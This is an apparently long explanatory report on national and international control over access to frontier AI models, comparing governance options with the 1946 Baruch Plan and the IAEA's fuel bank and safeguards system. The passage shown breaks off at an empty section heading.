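# National and International Control over Access to Frontier AI

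## What control over AI access is, and what giving it up would mean

Control over access to frontier AI is the power to decide who may use, test, copy or build the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, hold most of that power, but their home governments can overrule them. In June 2026 an American export order led the developer Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Other governments depend on such decisions but have no formal say in them.

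Proposals to move some of this power to an international body predate that order. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI called for an agency for very advanced AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea. Within a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single institution had faded, and many people expected several overlapping ones. What governments would give up depends a good deal on at which stage of a model's development they hold this power.

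### The points of control

A developer needs chips in a data centre to train a model. Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The developer then lets some outsiders test the model, decides whether to release it, and usually serves it to customers over the internet. Someone can block each of these stages, but it is not always the same person or organisation. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the stages as a chain that crosses borders and that no single organisation controls from start to finish.

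**Chips and data centres.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and chips from the American designer Nvidia supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker built partly on customs records, estimates that 72 per cent of AI chips since 2022 have gone to America and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also found that just five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies choose their customers, but the US government decides which countries may buy advanced chips, and it has tightened the rules for China since October 2022. Taiwan and the countries that build lithography machines could also restrict supply. Despite the controls,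 Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power, though its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

**Weights.** Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the developer, so the makers of closed models keep the weights on their own or a cloud provider's computers. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced the first export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. Other developers publish their weights, after which neither they nor their governments can take them back. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. British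 and American government testers ran the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Control over closed models therefore covers only the most advanced capabilities, and many lesser ones are already available in open models. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the American framework for new models, which the White House has not published, does not restrict open models after their release.

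**Hosted access.** Most customers send requests over the internet to a model on the provider's computers and never receive the weights. The provider can check who they are, log what they do and block them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would limit the most capable systems to hosted access so that each use can be traced to an accountable party. These controls also make it easy to cut off a whole country. The provider's home government can order it to do so, and an allied government whose ministries depend on the model can ask for access to continue but cannot require it.

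**Early access for testers.** Before releasing a model, developers let selected outsiders test it for dangerous abilities, so these testers learn about it before the public does. The developer chooses the testers and how much access they get. Often they can only put questions to the model and read its answers, without seeing its internal workings, which makes the tests weaker, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump ordered his officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the US government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with the government (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Among US allies, Britain already has a testing body, and Germany decided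 on 8 June 2026 to set up its own, according to LawAI. It is unclear whether these bodies will get early access to American models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as an open question whether the American framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

Formally, the decision to release a model belongs to the company. Trump's order expressly creates no mandatory licence for releases. Yet later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after officials agreed in July. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group hostile to the administration, calls this licensing in all but name in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access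 to frontier AI models*, 2026). The two accounts differ less than they appear to, because a company that has just watched a rival lose its market overnight will ask the government before releasing a model, even if no licence is required. Beijing also wants a say over releases, as Li (2026) reports in *AI's new gatekeepers*. Allied governments have no formal part in the decision in either country.

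### Why the power sits in two countries

The most obvious reason is money. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual size in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and draws as much as 180 megawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre costs close to forty billion. Experienced researchers are also scarce, and power connections take years. Matching an older model quickly becomes cheaper, because better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A determined state can therefore build the equivalent of last year's model, but this helps little if the concern is this year's.

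Governments have spent money to reduce their dependence on foreign AI, with mixed results. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by a Washington think tank, tracks 185 government-backed projects. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. The index also includes the widely cited figure that 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. That figure uses data from mid-2025 and is slightly higher than Epoch AI's later count of where chips have gone, but both sources rank countries in the same order.

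China is a distant second in hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China's influence over access to AI comes more from its developers, whose open models are the main alternative to American ones, and from its government's ability to stop them publishing the next generation of models.

A country can host a data centre without controlling who may use the models that run in it. Kenya, for example, is using its cheap geothermal power to attract a data-centre campus with foreign partners, who bring the hardware and the platforms. A restricted American model could in principle run there, but the Kenyan government would have no say over whether a Kenyan hospital could use it.

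### Delegation, pooling and national discretion

Political scientists distinguish two ways states give authority away, delegation and pooling. In delegation, states grant authority to a body that can then act without asking each of them. In pooling, states decide jointly under a rule, such as majority vote, that can bind a state that disagrees. For example, thirty governments might pool authority in a council that admits users to restricted models by a two-thirds vote. If twenty voted yes, the user would get in even if the United States voted no. The governments would also be delegating authority if the council hired a director who cleared applicants between meetings.

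Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, measured delegation and pooling in 72 organisations and found almost no correlation between the two (0.02). The International Maritime Organization, which makes rules for shipping, decides many matters by majority vote but gives its staff little to do beyond secretarial work. The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, has a strong secretariat that can take member states to court, but its members keep their vetoes over final decisions. A state that delegates risks the body pursuing its own agenda, while a state that pools risks being outvoted. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, use the word delegation for both, which is convenient for legal analysis but hides this difference.

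Governments can make a commitment without delegating any authority. If two governments agree to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, they delegate authority only if they also authorise some body to act. Bradley and Kelley make the same point about G7 summits, where leaders may strike important bargains without having granted the group any authority in advance.

National discretion is a state's freedom to make the final decision itself, whatever an international body says. A state keeps this freedom if it has a veto in a council that otherwise decides by vote, or if the body's opinions are only advice. The sovereignty cost is what a state loses by accepting international control, which may be freedom of action, secrecy, or an advantage over rivals. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, observed that governments often prefer softer arrangements,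 with vaguer rules and weaker delegation, to binding ones with a strong third party.

Some countries would give up much more than others if a world body decided who could use frontier AI. The United States would lose a means of influence it has already used. Kenya has no such influence to lose and might gain a vote. It could still face conditions, as the United Arab Emirates did when it accepted American export terms and limits on its dealings with China in return for a huge data-centre campus. But enthusiasm for delegation among countries without frontier developers is weak evidence that it will happen, because it depends on the consent of the United States and China.

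### A ladder of powers

International bodies hold very different amounts of power. In a hypothetical case, a hospital network in Kenya wants to use a restricted American model to find security holes in its patient-record system. The developer is willing to provide access, but the US government has not cleared the hospitals. The table shows what an international body could do about this, from the least power to the most.

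| Power | What the body may do | The Kenyan hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Gather evidence and make recommendations | It publishes an opinion that the hospitals can use the model safely. The US government is free to ignore it. |
| Set standards | Write the rules for safe access | It specifies the identity checks and logs that a hospital needs. The network meets them and still waits for American permission. |
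| Inspect | Visit sites, read records, test models and report | Its inspectors confirm that the safeguards work and that nobody has passed the access on. |
| Decide who gets access | Grant or refuse permission | It admits the hospitals, and the developer must serve them even if the US government objects. |
| Own the technology | Hold the weights and run the computers | It serves the hospitals from its own data centre. No company or national government has to agree. |
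| Punish | Impose a penalty for breaking the rules | It fines a developer that cuts the hospitals off, or bars a hospital that lends its access to outsiders. |

Parts of this ladder follow Bradley and Kelley, who sort delegated authority into eight types, including research and advice, regulation, and monitoring and enforcement. The ladder also includes ownership, which is not one of their types, because a body with its own copy of the weights does not depend on anyone else to carry out its decisions.

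The order is only a rough guide to how much control a government gives up. Legally binding standards can constrain a government more than inspectors who come by invitation, and a body may hold a power high in the order without holding those below it. Of the six powers, punishment fits the order least well. Bradley and Kelley note that most enforcement by international bodies amounts to peer pressure, though some bodies can suspend a member's vote and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. A penalty can back up a duty to file reports as easily as a decision on access. The powers can also be divided among several bodies. If the Carnegie Endowment is right that several institutions will share the field, one might advise and another inspect while governments continue to decide on access.

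### Checking and deciding

The largest step on the ladder is from letting a body inspect states to letting it make decisions for them. Talk of "an IAEA for AI" tends to blur this distinction, but a government can consistently accept one and refuse the other.

Suppose the United States promised to judge foreign hospitals by the same published criteria, wherever they were. A body with the power to check could read the licensing records and report that refusing the Kenyan network a permit broke the promise, but the refusal would stand until the US government changed its mind. A body with the power to decide would issue the permit itself. A state that agrees to checks mostly gives up secrecy but keeps the choice of who gets a permit, which it would lose to a body that decides. A government that opens its own data centres to inspectors may also get inspectors into its rival's, and a state might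 accept that trade while rejecting any outside say over its companies' customers.

Some monitoring comes close to decision-making. Bradley and Kelley point out that certain monitoring bodies may only collect and circulate information, while others may formally declare a state in breach, which can trigger sanctions elsewhere. A body that decides who gets access also needs some way to check that the developer obeys, but inspectors can work for decades without deciding anything about access.

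Inspection may also require states to give up more in AI than the comparison with nuclear inspection suggests. An inspector who examines the inside of a frontier model could learn things worth stealing, and developers already limit most outside testers to asking the model questions and reading its answers. Governments may therefore not readily accept AI inspection, even though it leaves final decisions to them. The nine cases ahead, five from nuclear, chemical and dual-use technology and four from AI, are judged by the rung that each body reached and by whether states let it check them, decide for them, or do both.

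## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under a world authority

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take over the world's uranium and every plant that could turn it into bomb material. This is close to the top of the ladder of powers, because the authority would have owned the technology and licensed other people's use of it. The proposal failed within a year. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on who should give up what first, and Stalin probably would not have accepted the concessions in any order.

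The UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out controls. Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council plus Canada. It could only make recommendations, and its reports went to the Security Council, where any of the five great powers could veto them. The American delegate needed a proposal, so Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave most of the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired them, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the best known of the five. Their March 1946 paper is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

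### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the scheme they had started from, in which governments would promise not to build bombs, keep their own atomic plants, and let inspectors in. Their main reason was political. Governments would compete with and fear one another as long as they ran plants that they could readily turn to making bombs, and the group thought that no inspectorate, however skilled, could cope with that pressure. The technology made inspection harder still, because producing atomic power and making a bomb involve most of the same steps. An inspector in a lawful plant would therefore be looking for a bad intention or a small quantity of missing material.

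A single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able scientists would take such a dreary job, and thought inspectors who did no research would fail to recognise a new kind of plant. They also expected suspicion to reinforce itself, since a government that fears its neighbour is cheating has a reason to cheat as well.

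The 1946 plan would have allowed only an international body to mine uranium. Anyone else's uranium mine would have been a violation, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would no longer have had to judge motives. This depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, which meant that whoever controlled the ore controlled every later step. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process.

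The consultants called this body the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that it would learn of new dangers first. Governments and companies could still run research reactors, make medical isotopes and eventually generate power, under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority. If the Authority suspected a secret plant somewhere it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let inspectors in.

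The plan's line between safe and dangerous work depended partly on denaturing, which meant mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who study the episode for lessons about AI and similar technologies in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a speculative fix that later experience did not bear out. Within weeks of the plan's publication, it was criticised by other scientists and by General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project and a member of Acheson's own committee.

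The Authority also could not have defended the plants it owned. The consultants admitted that any guards there would be only a token force, and the host country could seize the plants at any time. The consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles across countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others could seize the ones on theirs. Security would still depend on a balance between states, even though an international body held legal title to the technology.

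### Punishment and the veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposal and rewrote parts of it. He kept the Authority but reduced its control over mining to leave room for private companies. His biggest addition was punishment for violations, which the consultants had written very little about.

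Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), listed five offences, among them possessing a bomb, separating bomb material and seizing one of the Authority's plants. He wanted penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible. Under the UN Charter, however, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five great powers agreed, so any of the five could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted no veto in such cases. He reasoned that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving little time for debate.

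In the language of international institutions, the consultants had concentrated on delegation and Baruch added pooling, since the Soviet Union could now be outvoted on whether it should be punished. It is hard to see what the United States gained by this. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the UN would collapse anyway. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace added that the other signatories would then be free to act as they saw fit, up to declaring war. Even Baruch's team was unsure that a threat of force was credible. Hancock, a member of the delegation, wrote after a talk with Oppenheimer in April that it would strain America's "moral fibre" to drop atomic bombs on a country merely for breaking the rules.

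The clause put Moscow at a disadvantage because the United States and its friends had a majority in the Security Council. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international control organisation would in practice be American. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he had left himself little room to compromise.

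### Gromyko's counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with an opposing plan. Governments would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would handle the exchange of scientific information and compliance with the treaty. The veto in the Security Council would remain.

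Gromyko at first played down the importance of inspection. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report of 31 July, he told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. He also denied that he wanted to leave punishment entirely to national governments, saying the Security Council could impose sanctions too. But as long as they kept the veto, the Soviet Union and the United States could each block sanctions against themselves.

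In the autumn the Soviet Union came to accept international inspection, at least on paper. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, from the Wilson Center, traces the change through Stalin's papers. In October Skobel'tsyn warned his superiors that the Soviet side looked weak because it appeared to oppose any verification. On 7 November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin to approve permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. By December Gromyko also accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote, but the Soviet Union still refused to let a majority punish states.

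### Who gives up what first

The starting point of any such plan favours one side. The consultants proposed extending control from raw materials to production and then to explosives, but insisted only that raw materials come first. They left most of the remaining timetable to negotiators, including the date on which America would stop making bombs. Baruch was firmer on that date, insisting that America would stop only once controls were working and governments had agreed on penalties.

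| Stage | What the United States would give up | What the Soviet Union would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Governments discuss a treaty | Some secret theory, enough for others to judge the plan | Nothing yet |
| The Authority takes control of uranium and thorium | Its deposits and most of its remaining scientific secrets; it may still make bombs | Its deposits, and the secrecy of its territory, because surveyors must be able to search it |
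| The Authority takes over production | Its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the know-how to run them | Any production plants of its own |
| The Authority takes over explosives | Its bombs and the knowledge of how to build them | Any weapons work of its own |

If the arrangement had broken down after the second stage, the United States would still have had its bombs, its factories and detailed information about Soviet uranium, while the Soviet Union would have had some American theory. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures would save a capable country no more than one of the five years it would otherwise need to build a bomb. The consultants said openly that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed during the transition, and they presented this as a merit, which it was from an American point of view.

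Wallace told Truman in July that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this later decision a hidden American veto. They slightly overstate the case when they describe the uranium survey as a Soviet concession that America did not match, because Baruch proposed surveying the whole world's deposits and the United States had its own secrets to lose, including a covert effort to buy up high-grade ore. But the survey would have left the United States with its bombs. For Stalin, a map of Soviet mines and plants was also a list of targets for an American air force that had already dropped two atomic bombs, and foreigners travelling freely in the country might threaten his regime. *Pravda*'s first detailed attack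 on the plan concentrated on its stages and on why America could keep making bombs through most of them.

Gromyko's order had the opposite flaw. If his treaty had failed after three months, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether anyone in the Soviet Union was building one. According to the US Department of Energy's history, published by OSTI, Washington would not surrender its deterrent without adequate controls because American troops were going home quickly while a large Soviet army remained in Europe. The United States would have given up fewer bombs than almost anyone realised. In January 1946, American war planners assumed they had 196, but the true number was about seven. The United States could presumably also have rebuilt them faster than a rival could build its first, but without inspection it could not have found out about a Soviet programme in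 time.

A better timetable might have softened these objections, for example by pairing each Soviet disclosure with a halt in some part of American production. But inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would still have shown it where to strike the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any system could have satisfied Washington without Moscow seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's existence.

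### Secrecy by law

While Baruch was negotiating for international control, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put atomic energy under a domestic civilian commission and restricted other countries' access to nuclear information. The act barred exchanges with foreign governments, even on industrial uses, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Senate approved it by voice vote and the House by 265 to 79, according to Surf Wiki. Truman signed it on 1 August, seven weeks after Baruch's speech.

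Britain and Canada were not exempt from the restrictions on sharing atomic information, although both had taken part in the wartime project. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed during the war to cooperate on atomic development, but they kept the agreement so secret that Truman did not know of it when he took office, and he ignored it after he found out. Britain, which had restarted its own project after Hiroshima, tested a bomb in October 1952. By then, Congress had allowed a narrow exception through Public Law 235 (1951), which let the government share certain restricted data with other nations after a decision by the president and notice to Congress.

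The act showed how little Congress was inclined to share before a treaty was ratified, though it did not strictly contradict the Baruch Plan, which also made most disclosures depend on ratification. According to OSTI's account of the first months after the war, polls from September 1945 found that about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets with other nations. Any treaty would have needed the Senate's consent. The dispute over the act, which was about whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme, also took up much of the political energy of the scientists, who were the strongest lobby for international control.

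### The vote of December 1946

Baruch forced a decision, and on 30 December the commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes over punishment, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the New York Herald Tribune, reported the result as a triumph for the American plan and noted how much the members agreed on apart from the veto.

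The victory had no legal effect. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and in March 1947 the Council only asked for another report. Talks continued into 1948, with the Soviet Union still asking for a ban on the weapons first. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### Did the United States mean it?

Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson had succeeded. The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a 1972 study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls the plan an "early, serious attempt" at control. Shane Maddock, by contrast, has argued that Baruch designed it as an obvious propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe take a position between these views. In their account, Lilienthal's consultants sincerely believed that their scheme could work, while Baruch and his circle wanted a deal only if America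 had to make no substantial compromise. They write that by mid-1946 the administration had stopped hoping for agreement and was negotiating mainly so that Moscow would take the blame.

That seems right, and it makes the sincerity of the offer less important. Several people revised the offer in turn, and each made it safer for the United States and harder for the Soviet Union to accept.

Whether a more generous version could have passed depends mostly on Stalin. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. The best evidence that Stalin might have agreed is the Soviet turn towards inspection in November 1946. Holloway thinks Stalin needed a reasonable-sounding counterproposal to deny the United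 States any political gain from its monopoly, and does not read the turn as a sign that he wanted an agreement.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that removing any single cause of failure would not have saved the plan. American officials saw little urgency because many expected to keep the monopoly for years. Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use poor ore. Zaidi and Dafoe think only drastic changes might have made a difference, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the two powers. They warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American. Even so, Stalin's bomb programme and the problem of inspection would each have been enough to defeat most versions of the plan.

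Writers on AI have drawn different lessons from the plan's failure. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames governments for clinging to sovereignty against humanity's interest, and wants future agreements to make giving it up politically easier. This account leaves out how reasonable each government's fear was, given what the other was asking it to do first. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests more cautiously that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly.

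The consultants relied most on being able to treat every unauthorised uranium mine as a warning sign, which they could do because hardly anyone had an ordinary use for uranium. The comparison with AI is weakest on this point. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that private companies develop AI, that it already has uses across the economy, and that governments could control the nuclear supply chain with much less disruption to industry. A large data centre full of advanced chips is a normal business investment, so an inspector who found one would have to work out what its owner was doing with it. The consultants had judged that task hopeless for atomic plants.

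## The International Atomic Energy Agency: from fuel supplier to inspector

On 8 December 1953, seven years after the Baruch Plan, US President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal to the UN General Assembly. Governments with nuclear material would give some of it to a new international agency, which would store it and supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in Vienna in 1957, but it has supplied very little fuel. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" have in mind its powers of inspection, which Eisenhower's speech hardly mentioned.

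### The pool that stayed almost empty

According to the Nuclear Museum's transcript, Eisenhower asked governments to contribute uranium and fissionable materials from their stockpiles "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence". No country had to admit inspectors first, which he presented as the plan's great virtue. The plan also suited the United States. He wrote in his diary that week that America could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, reasonably objected that more reactors would mean more plutonium for bombs.

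The IAEA's Statute, which an international conference adopted unanimously in October 1956, gave the Agency wide formal powers over fuel. Members may offer material to the Agency, and its Board of Governors, now 35 states, decides how to use it. A donor may not choose which project gets its uranium or insist that the Agency store it separately. The Agency may also require the countries it assists to deposit surplus plutonium with it. This would have put the Agency close to the top of the ladder of powers, since it would have both owned fuel and decided who should get it, but governments did not have to donate any.

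The suppliers donated very little. In *Statement by the President at the Conference on the Statute*, Eisenhower (1956) repeated his proposal and offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. Most of this material never reached anyone through the Agency, because the suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly. The United States had already negotiated agreements with 39 nations, according to an American statement to the conference archived by the human rights group ICAAD.

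A bilateral agreement let the United States choose the recipient, set the terms, send its own inspectors and win customers for American reactor builders. The Soviet Union made similar arrangements with its allies. Recipients had little reason to wait for the Agency's help, since the United States would pay up to $350,000 towards a research reactor and the Agency had no money to match that. Uranium was also plentiful, so by the end of the decade nobody needed a shared pool to relieve a shortage.

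In 1958 Japan asked the Agency for three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor, apparently in part to get the supply system working. The Agency had no stock of its own and had to look for a donor. Canada donated the uranium, and in 1959 the Agency sold it to Japan, its first sale, on condition that Japan accept inspection. The Agency added little, since Canada and Japan could have signed much the same contract without it. Most later sales were small lots for research reactors.

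The Agency returned to the idea half a century later, on a modest scale. In December 2010 the Board approved a bank of low-enriched uranium, the fuel of ordinary power reactors. The Agency owns the uranium and has kept it since 2019 at a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes, about enough for one full core in a large reactor. Donors gave roughly $150 million, a third of it from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit backed by the investor Warren Buffett.

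A country can buy fuel from the bank only if a disruption has cut off its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. All its peaceful nuclear material must be under inspection, the Agency must have found no diversion, and the Board must have no open question about the country's compliance. The country must pay the market price in advance. The Director General applies these conditions without a new Board vote, so in this case governments did delegate a decision about access, but only for supply of last resort. A country in dispute with the Agency does not qualify, although it has the most reason to fear being cut off. No country bought fuel from the bank in its first five years.

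### Why governments handed over inspection

Governments that would not give up their fuel were quite willing to let the Agency inspect it. When a supplier sent its own inspectors into a customer's reactor, the customer was irritated, and other countries had to take the supplier's word that the inspections were strict. In 1963 the United States began transferring the inspections under its bilateral agreements to the Agency, starting with Japan. At about the same time, the Soviet Union dropped its early opposition to Agency inspection. Both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and the Soviet Union worried especially about West Germany.

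The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, turned this into a general rule. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but the treaty sets no deadline. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection that detect diversion of material to weapons. In return, the treaty recognises the non-nuclear members' right to civilian nuclear technology and promises them help with it.

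A country with no plans for a bomb gave up a moderate amount of sovereignty by accepting safeguards. It had to accept paperwork, visits and some risk to commercial secrets, and it got access to reactors and some assurance about its neighbours. Refusing became harder when the exporting countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material a condition of supply. Control over fuel therefore helped to spread inspection, but the exporting countries exercised that control rather than the Agency.

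### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin when a government declares its nuclear material to the Agency and provides the design of every plant that handles it. Agency staff check the design on site and divide the plant into zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator keeps the records, and the government sends the Agency regular reports of stocks and movements.

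About once a year the operator takes a full physical inventory, which inspectors check with their own measurements. The Agency then calculates how much material is missing from the books:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 400 and ships 380. It should have 120 kilograms left, but the inventory comes to only 114. The missing 6 kilograms could be stuck in the pipes or be a measurement error, or someone could have taken them. For this kind of plant, the Agency expects errors with a standard deviation of about 0.5 per cent of the material passing through, which here is 2 kilograms. If nothing is really missing, a gap of more than 3.3 kilograms should turn up only about once in twenty years, so the operator has to explain this one.

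The Agency uses as its benchmark the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It aims to detect a diversion within a set time, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months if it is still in spent fuel |
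| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months if it is in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

The imaginary plant's 6 kilograms fall short of a bomb, but a second year like it would bring the total to 12.

Accounting works much less well at large plants. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to extract about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from spent fuel. The Agency expects an error of about 1 per cent at such plants, so the standard deviation would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors accept one false alarm in twenty years, an annual balance would give them a 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion only if it reached about 260 kilograms, or 3.3 standard deviations. They would need more frequent balances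 and other kinds of evidence to do better.

Seals and cameras provide some of that evidence. An inspector who has measured a container of plutonium can close it with a numbered seal, and a colleague who finds the seal intact months later does not need to measure the contents again. Cameras can show that nobody has moved fuel out of a storage pond. The Agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". If it lapses, inspectors have to find and measure the material again.

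During visits, inspectors compare the plant's ledgers with the government's reports, count fuel assemblies and take samples for the Agency's laboratories. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which can pick up specks of enriched uranium years after someone has handled it. Inspectors cannot shut down a plant or seize its material. They report problems to the Director General, who takes them to the Board.

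The Board can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote, and no member has a veto. In the terms of the first section, states have delegated the checking to the Agency's staff and pooled the judgment among 35 governments. The Statute requires the Board to call on the state to correct the breach and to report it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Agency can stop its assistance, ask for the return of material it has supplied, and suspend the state's membership rights. The Security Council decides on binding sanctions, and the five recognised weapon states still hold the veto there that Baruch wanted to take away.

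### Iraq and the search for undeclared plants

Until 1991 inspectors spent nearly all their time on material that governments had declared. Iraq, an NPT member, took advantage of this. Inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site. The Agency had the right to request special inspections of undeclared places, but had never used it to look for a hidden programme and had little information about where to look.

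After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 gave the Agency far wider powers there than it had anywhere else. Its inspectors uncovered a large secret programme that included calutrons, a type of electromagnetic machine the United States had used to enrich uranium during the Second World War. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying the equipment away.

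In 1992 the Board confirmed the Agency's right to special inspections and asked governments to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The earlier deadline was 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that a state signs with the Agency. Under the Protocol, governments also report on uranium mines, the manufacture of sensitive equipment and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can go to any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection, and they can take samples at other locations.

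The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) calls the Protocol indispensable for assurance that a country has no undeclared material. Iraq's deception led to a much better system, but no state has to sign the Protocol. A government planning a similar deception can refuse, although refusing now attracts suspicion. Iran signed the Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily for a little over two years without ratifying it (IAEA, 2025).

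### Coverage and money

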